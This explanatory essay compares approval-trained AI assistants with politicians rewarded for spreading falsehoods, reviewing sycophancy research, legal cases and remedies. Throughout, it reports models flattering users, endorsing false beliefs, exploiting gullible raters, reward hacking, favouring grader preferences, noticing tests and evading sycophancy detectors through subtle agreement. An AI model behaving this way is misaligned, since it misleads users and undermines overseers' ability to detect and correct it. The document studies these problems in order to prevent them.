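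In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). According to PsyPost, people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them. This suggests a reward for agreement in political conversations, but the result combines all participants, so it doesn't show whether one party's supporters enjoy agreement more.

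DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. The researchers defined a misconception as a belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists. They instructed GPT-4.1 to correct each participant's belief truthfully in a short conversation. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and it fell among both Democrats and Republicans.

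Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After the strongest warning, the correction's effect was 28% smaller. People also argued more, found the model less persuasive and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The warning may have reduced the effect more among Democrats, but the groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance.

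The same correction can therefore earn less approval when people think the assistant favours the other side. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. If Republicans also rated its corrections lower, this might reflect distrust of ChatGPT rather than a preference for false claims. The experiment can't show whether they would have rated an answer that endorsed a false claim higher, because nobody received one.

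He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with left-leaning or right-leaning chatbots. Correct verdicts reduced trust in false headlines among both liberals and conservatives, and chatbots that seemed politically distant from the user were no less effective. Wrong verdicts also changed people's trust, so users often failed to notice the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers measured trust in the headlines, which could fall even if the person disliked the chatbot's answer.

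In the second of their two experiments, people could choose their chatbot. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. He and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity for fact-checks. If people sort themselves this way, each assistant would get ratings mostly from one side, and training could adapt it to that side even without profiles of individual users. Each assistant would then be more like a politician with a loyal following than like a single assistant that serves everyone.

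None of this shows that assistants face the partisan pattern found among legislators, who post to a public audience. A Republican who asks an assistant a question in private may not reward a false answer any more than a Democrat would.

### Whether models make more mistakes when they argue for one side

A model's accuracy can depend on which side it argues for, even if its users all rate answers alike. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai discuss research in which chatbots promoted political candidates in several countries. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than chatbots promoting left-leaning ones. This was true across countries and models, even when the chatbots were instructed to stay truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge may be uneven.

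The chatbots that He and colleagues tested differed in the same direction, though only slightly. Both used GPT-5.1, but one could search only left-leaning outlets, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Breitbart and Newsmax. Each also had instructions to reflect its side's principles. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80–86%. For false headlines, the ranges were 90–91% and 85–91%.

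The sources probably explain part of that difference. There is no evidence in either case that users rewarded the mistakes, so these findings don't show a partisan reward for falsehood. But they suggest another way personalisation could make answers less accurate. An assistant that adapts to conservative users by relying on weaker sources, or by arguing a side it knows less about, may give them more false information even if they would have preferred the truth.

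## Where the comparison fails: training and public accountability

A legislator who sees a dubious link do well can decide not to post another, but a model in training has no such choice because the developer directly changes its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Legislators also post in public under their own names, whereas an assistant usually answers one person in private. Both differences limit how far the evidence about politicians applies to AI.

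### How rewards change politicians and models

In the studies that followed the same American legislators over time, their posts shifted by only a percent or two after a week of high engagement. Models can change far more. In the idealised formula for RLHF, a reward gap of half a point can raise the rate at which a model endorses a false belief from 20% to 65% if the optimisation pressure is high. We can't express the difference as a ratio, because the first figure comes from real people and the second from invented scores. But we would expect models to respond more, since a legislator may never look at the engagement numbers and has many other reasons for posting.

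Some models may also learn what earns a good score. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI on the preferences of the *grader*, the person or program that scores a response. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour those preferences over the user's instructions. A model that acts on a guess about its grader resembles a politician reading the crowd more than a model with only a habit of agreeing does. It might flatter people in situations its training never covered. But it still can't ignore the next round of training the way a politician can ignore likes.

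Nobody designs the reward a legislator gets. Followers decide what to like, the platform decides how widely to show the post, and neither is trying to produce honest legislators. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses the reward signals and how much each one counts, and OpenAI writes that this mixture "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". Suppose an answer that endorses a user's mistake scores half a point more for approval than a correction does, and a full point less for accuracy. If there are no other signals, the endorsement earns more overall only when approval makes up more than two thirds of the total weight. The developer can change that weight before the next training run, though this helps little with questions such as marriage advice, where it has no good way to score accuracy. A legislator may also weigh extra attention against a reputation for honesty, but nobody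 else can see or adjust those weights.

Developers can also undo a change to a model, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. No one can reverse a change in a legislator's behavior this way. Voters can replace a legislator at the next election, and colleagues can censure one sooner, but they have to act on each legislator separately.

A rollback brings back the old version's faults, and the default assistant that Naveed and Fain tested was fairly agreeable even without instructions to flatter. A rollback also doesn't correct what users came to believe before it happened. And it works only when the company runs the model on its own servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as Meta has done with Llama, people can keep using the copies they downloaded.

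### Whether the company is the better comparison

The politician's nearest counterpart may be the company that makes the assistant. Like a politician, a company watches approval figures, has some idea of what its audience enjoys, and decides what to show the public. It can also act against those figures. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because users in a trial liked it, then withdrew it within days.

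After that episode, OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good. A politician might similarly resolve not to share a popular story without checking it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, because they may never hear about a launch it blocked. They can more easily check another promise from the same post, to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

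The comparison works for the decision to release a model, but poorly for individual falsehoods. A legislator can read a story before sharing it, while a company that releases a model in effect approves a vast number of answers that nobody has read. Its user approval ratings are averages, so they don't show which answers were false. The company can therefore gain from false answers that nobody there decided to give.

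Unlike voters, customers can't vote a company out, but they can leave for a rival at any time. Some have strong reasons to punish mistakes, since a business that uses an assistant to write software loses money when the code is wrong. A legislator's followers rarely lose anything so directly when a story the legislator shared turns out to be false.

| | Politician | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
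| What approval can change | What the politician decides to post | How likely the model is to give each response | Which signals the company trains on, and which model it releases |
| Who sets the reward | Followers and the platform | The developer | Users, customers and investors |
| How other goals count | Through the politician's own judgement | Through other reward signals | Through company policy, competition and law |
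| How to reverse a change | Persuade or replace the politician | Retrain the model or restore an earlier version | Change the company's managers or rules |

Research on whether politicians respond to attention is therefore a better guide to how companies decide on releases than to what happens during training. Even for those decisions, it provides only an analogy, because no one has studied enough releases to estimate how strongly companies respond to approval.

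### What restrains politicians

Opponents and reporters can use a public post against its author. This threat is often weak for state legislators because they get little press coverage. Biswas and colleagues add that platforms often apply looser moderation rules to government officials than to other users.

#### Elections

The aftermath of the 2020 presidential election shows that a state legislator can make a false claim and suffer little for it. In *The Consequences of Elite Action Against Elections*, Porter, Harden and colleagues (2025) studied about 3,100 Republican state legislators, a fifth of whom had publicly challenged Donald Trump's defeat. Some had posted claims that the election was stolen or played down the attack on the Capitol. Others had used their office, for example by signing letters calling for an audit of the results. Sixteen had been at the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

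The researchers compared each of these groups with Republicans who had done nothing similar, giving more weight to those who resembled the group in ideology, seniority, district and earlier election results. They then estimated what happened to each group afterwards.

| Outcome | Posted online | Acted in office | Went to the Capitol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through the next primary | Almost no change | Almost no change | 8 percentage points lower |
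| General election vote share, among those who ran | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Standing among all legislators, judged by who sponsored bills together | Almost no change | Almost no change | 7 percentile points lower |
| Standing among Democrats, judged the same way | Almost no change | Almost no change | 14 percentile points lower |
| Share of the state party's campaign money | Slightly higher | Lower | Lowest |

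The first group most resembles legislators who post low-credibility links, and its members faced almost no penalty. If their posts also drew extra attention, as Republicans' low-credibility links did, they benefited from posting at very little risk.

Even the penalty for going to the Capitol, eight percentage points among 16 legislators, amounts to about one extra person who failed to get through a primary. Amanda Chase, a Virginia state senator who told a crowd outside the Capitol that the election had been stolen, lost a 2023 primary by 1.7 points, and that one defeat would account for most of the effect. Most of the study's estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance.

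Porter and colleagues think that legislators escaped punishment for less prominent acts because few people noticed them. They measured the share of text in news articles about each group that concerned election denial. For legislators who went to the Capitol, the share was more than 30% in January 2021 and around 12% in later months. For those who had only posted online or acted in office, the share was almost the same as for legislators who had done neither.

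That explanation is plausible, but many Republican voters believed the election had been stolen and might have rewarded a legislator for saying so. In that case, more press coverage would not have produced a penalty. The researchers also took their list of legislators' actions from a 380-page document by a Democratic campaign organisation. Its entries are easy to verify, but it may have missed posts by obscure legislators. Any such legislators would have been in the comparison group, which would make a real penalty look smaller.

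Closer scrutiny does not guarantee a penalty either. Porter and colleagues cite research on members of Congress who voted against certifying the 2020 election result. These members worked less with the other party afterwards, but most of the studies found that they did not suffer at the next election and may have gained.

#### Fact-checks and notes

A warning about fact-checkers may make some legislators more careful. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) ran an experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine states before the 2012 election. They sent some legislators letters about how a bad rating from a fact-checker could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. Those legislators were less likely to get a negative rating or to have someone publicly question their accuracy.

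Such ratings and criticisms were rare whether or not a legislator got a letter, so the result depends on a small number of cases. It also dates from a time when legislators said much less on social media. State legislators wrote about two million posts a year on Twitter and Facebook in 2020 and 2021. A fact-checker can read only a tiny share of those posts, and a legislator who realises this has less reason to worry about the next letter.

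X relies partly on its users to correct misleading posts. They can propose a note, which X attaches to the post if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Notes may restrain a famous senator, but the median state legislator on Twitter had 489 followers, so a misleading post might never reach enough people willing to write and rate a note. Notes may also fail on subjects where the reward for low-credibility links is partisan, because people on both sides have to rate the note helpful.

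The best evidence of a reward for low-credibility links comes from legislators whom reporters mostly ignore, so their public accountability is a low standard for AI companies to meet. Comparing an assistant with a senator whom reporters follow closely would be a mistake.

### Who answers for an assistant's falsehoods

An AI assistant can't lose an election or pay damages, so responsibility for its false answers falls on the company that provides it, if on anyone. As of late 2026, courts and governments are still working out what that responsibility involves.

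#### Defamation

In June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. The summaries had connected two local publishers with scams, although none of the linked sources did so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own speech and issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. By mid-June, Google was contesting the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

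In the United States, a Delaware judge also refused on July 24 to dismiss a defamation suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck says that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, spread false accusations of sexual assault. The judge has not decided whether Google defamed anyone. Starbuck had brought a similar suit over a Meta chatbot, but dropped it.

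Under American law, public figures who sue for defamation must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. This standard is hard to apply when software wrote the statement and nobody at the company saw it. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses how Starbuck tries to get around this problem by arguing that Google deliberately built a bias against Starbuck into the model. Starbuck says the chatbot itself revealed this. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The theory seems weak, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may well confirm a baseless suspicion.

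Defamation law protects people from false statements about themselves, so it covers only a small part of what an assistant might get wrong. If an assistant tells a user that a dangerous symptom is harmless, it hasn't defamed anyone. And when an assistant does defame someone in a private conversation, that person may never find out.

#### Product liability

People harmed by a false answer can try to sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a California suit from July 2026 by a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. The pastor says the advice delayed treatment until a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. This case is more relevant to training on approval than the defamation suits are, because the alleged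 victim is the user. But a model can give bad medical advice for many reasons, so a verdict for the pastor would not show that training on approval had caused it.

Such claims may fail if courts decide that a chatbot isn't a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI made that argument in October 2026, when it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI also argued that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, but that argument would not help it against someone harmed by a falsehood.

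Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so a legislator's false post creates little legal risk for Facebook. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, and that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled the claims against it. A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't establish what the law requires of other companies.

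#### Attorneys general and consumer law

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, made the clearest official complaint about AI systems seeking approval in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, summarises the letter as a warning that sycophantic and delusional outputs are "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users, and may break existing state laws. It explains sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can include exploiting the people who evaluate it.

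Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the measures the attorneys general wanted, including safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. They asked the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026. Their letter was a request, but they can sue. The letter responded to suicides, a murder and other deaths, so a company could satisfy most of it without checking whether its assistant agrees with people about history or economics.

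Florida went further and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of hiding serious risks and playing down dangerous errors. According to Quartz (2026), Florida alleges that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users makes them emotionally dependent and pushes them towards paid subscriptions, and that OpenAI's marketing fails to mention how regularly ChatGPT produces false or invented statements.

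These are allegations, and much of the case has concerned which court should hear it. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In the latest reported step, on September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

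Consumer law may suit the problem of false answers better than defamation law. If Florida can show that OpenAI misled people about how reliable its product is, it does not have to find out what anyone at the company knew about a particular answer. But a company could respond by changing its advertising and leaving the training as it was.

#### Laws on manipulation and engagement

A few laws directly address manipulation by AI systems. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban is very unlikely to cover an assistant that tells a user they are right about a four-day working week. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that users are talking to a machine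 and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require the chatbot to tell the truth.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. Their answers could show whether a company profits when its users hear what they want to hear, but the inquiry does not require any company to change the reward used to train its chatbot.

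#### Outside evaluators

Lawsuits mostly begin after someone has been hurt. Outside evaluators could find a fault earlier, and OpenAI has begun to let some of them work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The assessments are therefore not mainly about what ChatGPT tells the public.

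Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, comes closest to addressing false answers. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developer wanted. A model that wins approval by endorsing mistakes would be reward hacking, but Transluce doesn't say whether the tests it will review cover that case.

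The terms give Transluce some independence. It takes no payment from OpenAI, controls what its report says, and can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides how much they see, and can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an unreleased model had learned to deceive people, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. That is unfortunate, because faults are easiest to fix before release.

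Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to investigate a different problem, whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, so it may learn something about OpenAI's reward signals. Mowshowitz quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

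Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. They also fall short of what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that month. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wants continuous assessments and wants evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Even its proposal puts the risks from companies' internal use of AI first, so someone who wanted to know whether ordinary users reward false answers would need a different assessment.

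### Whether private answers make AI harder to correct

Weak public accountability could make the problem worse in AI than in politics. A legislator's false post is public, and an opponent can bring it up two years later. When an assistant endorses a user's false belief, the only person who reads the answer may be that user, who is also the person least likely to object. If the user gives the answer a thumbs-up and the developer trains on that rating, the assistant becomes more likely to repeat the mistake in other conversations that nobody but the user involved will read.

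Personalisation makes these errors harder to find. A reporter who hears about a bad answer and asks the same question from a new account may get a good one, because nothing in that account suggests that the reporter holds the false belief. The company may have records of both conversations, but outsiders generally don't.

Developers, however, have more control over a model than anyone has over legislators. At least 567 Republican state legislators posted low-credibility links on Facebook in 2020 and 2021, and anyone who wanted them to stop would have had to persuade them one by one. A developer has only one or a few models to fix. It can also run a test that no researcher could run on a legislator, asking the same question thousands of times while varying only what the user seems to believe, then change the reward and test again. If a model endorses a mistake once in a thousand conversations,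 a test with 3,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

Outsiders can also run many of these tests on a public model without seeing real conversations, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with invented users. But they can't learn how often real users run into a fault, because those conversations are private. A company may also have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

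Central control also means that one bad update can reach every user at once. OpenAI rolled out its flattering version of GPT-4o to all its users within two days. Legislators make their mistakes separately, and in the Facebook data most Republicans posted no low-credibility links.

A false answer is probably easier to correct in an AI system than in a legislature once someone has found the cause. Finding the cause is harder, and the GPT-4o episode may make it look easier than it is. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, but the change in that model's behaviour was broad and conspicuous. If a model endorsed false beliefs only for people who enjoy it, the company would get no such warning. Those users would be satisfied, approval figures might rise slightly, and few people would be harmed seriously enough to sue. The developer would have to look for the fault with tests that don't depend on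 what users like, and accept some loss of approval to fix it.

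## How to keep an approval signal from rewarding falsehood

Developers can try to keep approval from rewarding falsehood when they collect ratings, when they turn those ratings into a reward, during training, and before release. No remedy tested so far is reliable by itself, and most of the evidence comes from small models or simulated users.

### Asking someone else to judge

The person who asked a question can be a poor judge of the answer. Suppose 20% of people believe that muscle can turn into fat and always prefer an answer that agrees with them, while everyone else prefers a correction. Believers rating answers to their own questions would choose the answer that agrees with them every time, whereas randomly chosen raters would choose it only 20% of the time.

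Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not shown, that independent raters would make reward models and the assistants trained on them less sycophantic. They suggest two causes of sycophancy. Raters may share the user's mistake, or they may know better but still choose the agreeable answer because it seems kinder to the user. Independent raters would address only the first cause.

Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of independent raters. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't learn to exploit that person's weaknesses the way it did with simulated users it could identify as gullible. The advantage disappears if raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for one of Anthropic's early datasets.

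A developer could test the conjecture by having users and strangers rate the same pairs of answers. It could then train one reward model on each set of ratings and compare the two models' reward gaps.

### Waiting for the outcome

People may also rate answers more accurately once they know how those answers turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. A language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. In one version, it rated the assistant right after the conversation. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as the television it had bought lacking the resolution it needed. Exaggerating can't improve that outcome, so the second version rewards exaggeration less.

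The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, judged by whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Instant thumbs-up ratings would have been nearly the same for the two assistants, although one misled people far more often. Delayed ratings helped much less with sycophancy in general. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on delayed ratings scored 0.667.

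Delaying feedback helps only if people discover the mistake. A buyer can check a television's resolution, but someone who wrongly believes that a neighbour is spying on them may never find out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Those in which the user seemed to have acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with regret, got a much lower share.

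This is probably the closest evidence from a real product that users reward falsehood. It is only a correlation, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a correction, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. Such conversations were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million, about one in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Most of these users gave no sign of changing their minds by the end of the conversation, so asking them again a week later might not have helped.

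Replacing ratings with long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week experiment with a representative sample of Americans. By the end, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic assistant as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A company that measured only whether users came back for advice would have counted this outcome as a success.

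Developers could instead ask people what they want from an assistant in general. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Those answers can guide the rules for paid raters, but they can't replace ratings of individual responses, because they don't show which responses are true.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer can also keep the ratings and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. In their idealised form of RLHF, the smallest penalty that stops training from making such endorsements more common is:

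penalty = ln(E ÷ C) ÷ β

As before, E and C are the averages of e^(β × reward) among endorsements and corrections respectively, and β is the optimisation pressure; ln is the natural logarithm. If E is smaller than C, training already favours corrections and the penalty is zero.

Suppose a model endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers, and every endorsement scores 0.5 more than every correction. Then E ÷ C is e^(0.5 × β), so the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure β. The table shows the effects of different penalties at a pressure of 4.

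| Penalty | Remaining reward gap | Endorsement rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 8% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 3% |

A penalty of 0.5 returns the rate to 20%, so training no longer adds to the problem, but the model still endorses the belief as often as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues chose the smallest sufficient penalty to preserve whatever else the model learns from people's ratings. For instance, the model can still learn to favor clear corrections over confusing ones, because the penalty doesn't change the scores of corrections. A developer that wants fewer false endorsements than before training needs a larger penalty.

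If scores vary, the average reward gap can be a bad guide to the penalty needed. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 endorsements out of 100 score 0 and the last one scores 5. Corrections score 0.95 more on average, and at a pressure of 0.5 the developer needs no penalty. But at a pressure of 2, the developer needs a penalty of about 1.7 because the single high-scoring endorsement dominates.

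Calculating a separate penalty for every question would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all of them. This can leave large errors on some subjects. Suppose a model starts out endorsing the mistake 20% of the time, and endorsements score 1 point more than corrections on 35% of questions and 0.2 points less on the rest. With a pressure of 2, a penalty of 0.4 keeps the overall rate at about 20%, but the model endorses the mistake 45% of the time on the first group of questions and 7% of the time on the second.

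#### Detecting agreement

To apply the penalty, a developer has to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the response endorses it. Without the first judgement, the penalty would also apply when the assistant agrees with users who are right. The second is hard to judge because a response can support a belief by choosing convenient facts without saying "you're right".

A detector that misses subtle agreement can make the problem look smaller while it grows. Suppose the model openly endorses a false belief in 16% of its answers and subtly endorses it in another 4%, and the detector catches only the open endorsements. Before any penalty, both kinds score 0.5 more than a correction. With a penalty of 0.5 on detected endorsements and a pressure of 4, open endorsements fall to 13%, which looks like an improvement, but subtle ones rise to 24%, and the total goes from 20% to 36%.

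In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman used an early version of such a penalty to make feedback on poems less sycophantic. They detected sycophancy with a *probe*, a simple classifier that read the reward model's internal calculations. They trained it on examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and weighted its score so that it usually counted somewhat less than the original reward.

This result is promising but narrow. The researchers selected responses rather than training a model on the corrected reward, so they did not test whether a model would learn to get around the probe. Flattering someone about a poem also differs from endorsing a false claim. The researchers warn that probes can be brittle, and outsiders can't build this kind of probe for a company's private reward model. Fein and colleagues later found that sycophancy resisted a repair based on a single internal pattern, which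 is another reason for caution.

One scoring scheme in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) has an AI model rate each response from −10 for disputing the user's premise to +10 for adopting it. A graded score could register mild agreement that a yes-or-no detector would miss, but it does not measure whether the premise is true.

*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for responses whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's. This seems poorly suited to preventing falsehood, because it could miss a calm endorsement of a mistake and penalize a sympathetic correction.

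### Safety data and AI judges during training

Developers can also mix approval with other goals. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. A Claude model wrote 3,600 conversations that invited the assistant to validate doubtful claims or take over a user's decisions. The researchers kept the 360 that seemed most likely to draw a bad response, and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each. This barely changed the rate of bad responses, though the AI grader that counted them was inconsistent. The mixture seems to have avoided the strong bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without correcting the model's existing faults.

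In Williams and colleagues' experiments, adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the models' scores on standard tests. A developer that relied on those tests would therefore have been misled into thinking the remedy had worked. The examples, which came from two public collections of human judgements about helpfulness and safety, may have taught the models to behave well in other situations without changing what earned approval in the simulated conversations.

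Having an AI judge remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. Williams and colleagues tried giving the judge a general instruction to look for harm, a more detailed set of principles, and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. None of these was clearly best.

In the therapy-like and political conversations, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the models still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. When the assistant booked tickets or advised people on taking a risk, the judge often missed the harm altogether, including when the booking assistant began talking people out of travelling.

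The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably catch more. A judge that can look up facts should also catch more false claims than one that only reads the conversation. But even a stricter judge needs a threshold, and the approval signal will favour whatever earns good ratings without crossing it.

Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious responses to the kinds of conversation the model trained on, because general tests may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Only the developer can easily do this, since it has the training conversations.

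### Tests before release

After withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over bad behaviour and said it would give more weight to feedback from staff who test models by hand. In some cases, it planned to offer a new model first to users who volunteer to test it.

The staff checks are probably the most useful of these changes, because staff had raised doubts about GPT-4o when the user ratings looked good. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. But someone who enjoys an assistant's agreement is unlikely to report it as a fault, and people who volunteer may like the product more than most.

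A release test also needs a way to judge advice on questions that have no factual answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's opinions in two settings. The researchers first ask the model, in five different wordings, to judge a person's action or opinion without addressing that person, and they take the majority verdict. Then they check whether the model gives that person the same verdict. A model that condemns an action in the first setting and approves of it in the second is adjusting its verdict to its audience. The method can't catch a model that is wrong in both settings.

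#### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Overt praise, the most obvious kind of sycophancy, has fallen, at least in OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports results from an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, which rated overt praise on a scale with a maximum of 3. ChatGPT's average fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

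Klem and Peters' own tests suggest that subtler forms are still common. They gave four assistants 1,000 posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and measured how often each assistant validated the person, softened its criticism or accepted the person's account. They also described 1,000 conflicts from each side, and counted how often the assistant told both people they were not at fault. The table averages these four measures for the consumer app and for the *API*, which developers use to send messages to a model directly.

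| Assistant | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Reading these figures as rates of bad advice would overstate the problem, since validating someone's feelings or softening criticism can be good manners. Telling both sides that they are blameless is harder to defend. ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, while DeepSeek did so 39 points less often. None of the four measures counts endorsements of false factual beliefs.

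The gap between app and API matters because researchers mostly test models through the API, while the public uses the app. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs. Results also depend on the test. A test of explicit agreement on factual questions ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models compared, while the test that Klem and Peters adapted had ranked it as the least. A company that says sycophancy has fallen should therefore specify which behaviour it measured and in which product.

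Newer models may do better, but their makers don't always give sycophancy much prominence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety, and sycophancy isn't among them, though OpenAI may still have tested for it. The card also warns that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and that finding no failures does not establish that it is reliable in other settings.

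Even a good test is useless if the company won't accept a less popular model. The accuracy-first assistant in Naveed and Fain's study would probably have lost an A/B test against the default.

### Remedies from social platforms

Social platforms have a similar problem with likes, and one response is to look for approval from people who usually disagree with each other. X does this for the notes its users write about misleading posts. A platform could also rank the posts themselves this way, so that a post rises only if it appeals to both political sides.

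An AI developer could use the same idea in a reward. Suppose an answer endorsing a false claim that is popular with one party gets approval from 80% of that party's supporters and 20% of the other's, while a correction gets approval from 45% of each. If the reward is average approval and the parties are the same size, the endorsement scores higher, by 50% to 45%. If the reward is the lower of the two parties' approval rates, the correction scores higher, by 45% to 20%.

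This would not help with mistakes that both sides share, such as the belief about muscle and fat, and it might favour vague answers that offend nobody. It also requires people from both sides to judge the same answer, so the developer couldn't rely on a thumbs-up from the user alone. Notes are even harder to apply here, because a private answer has no other readers to correct it.
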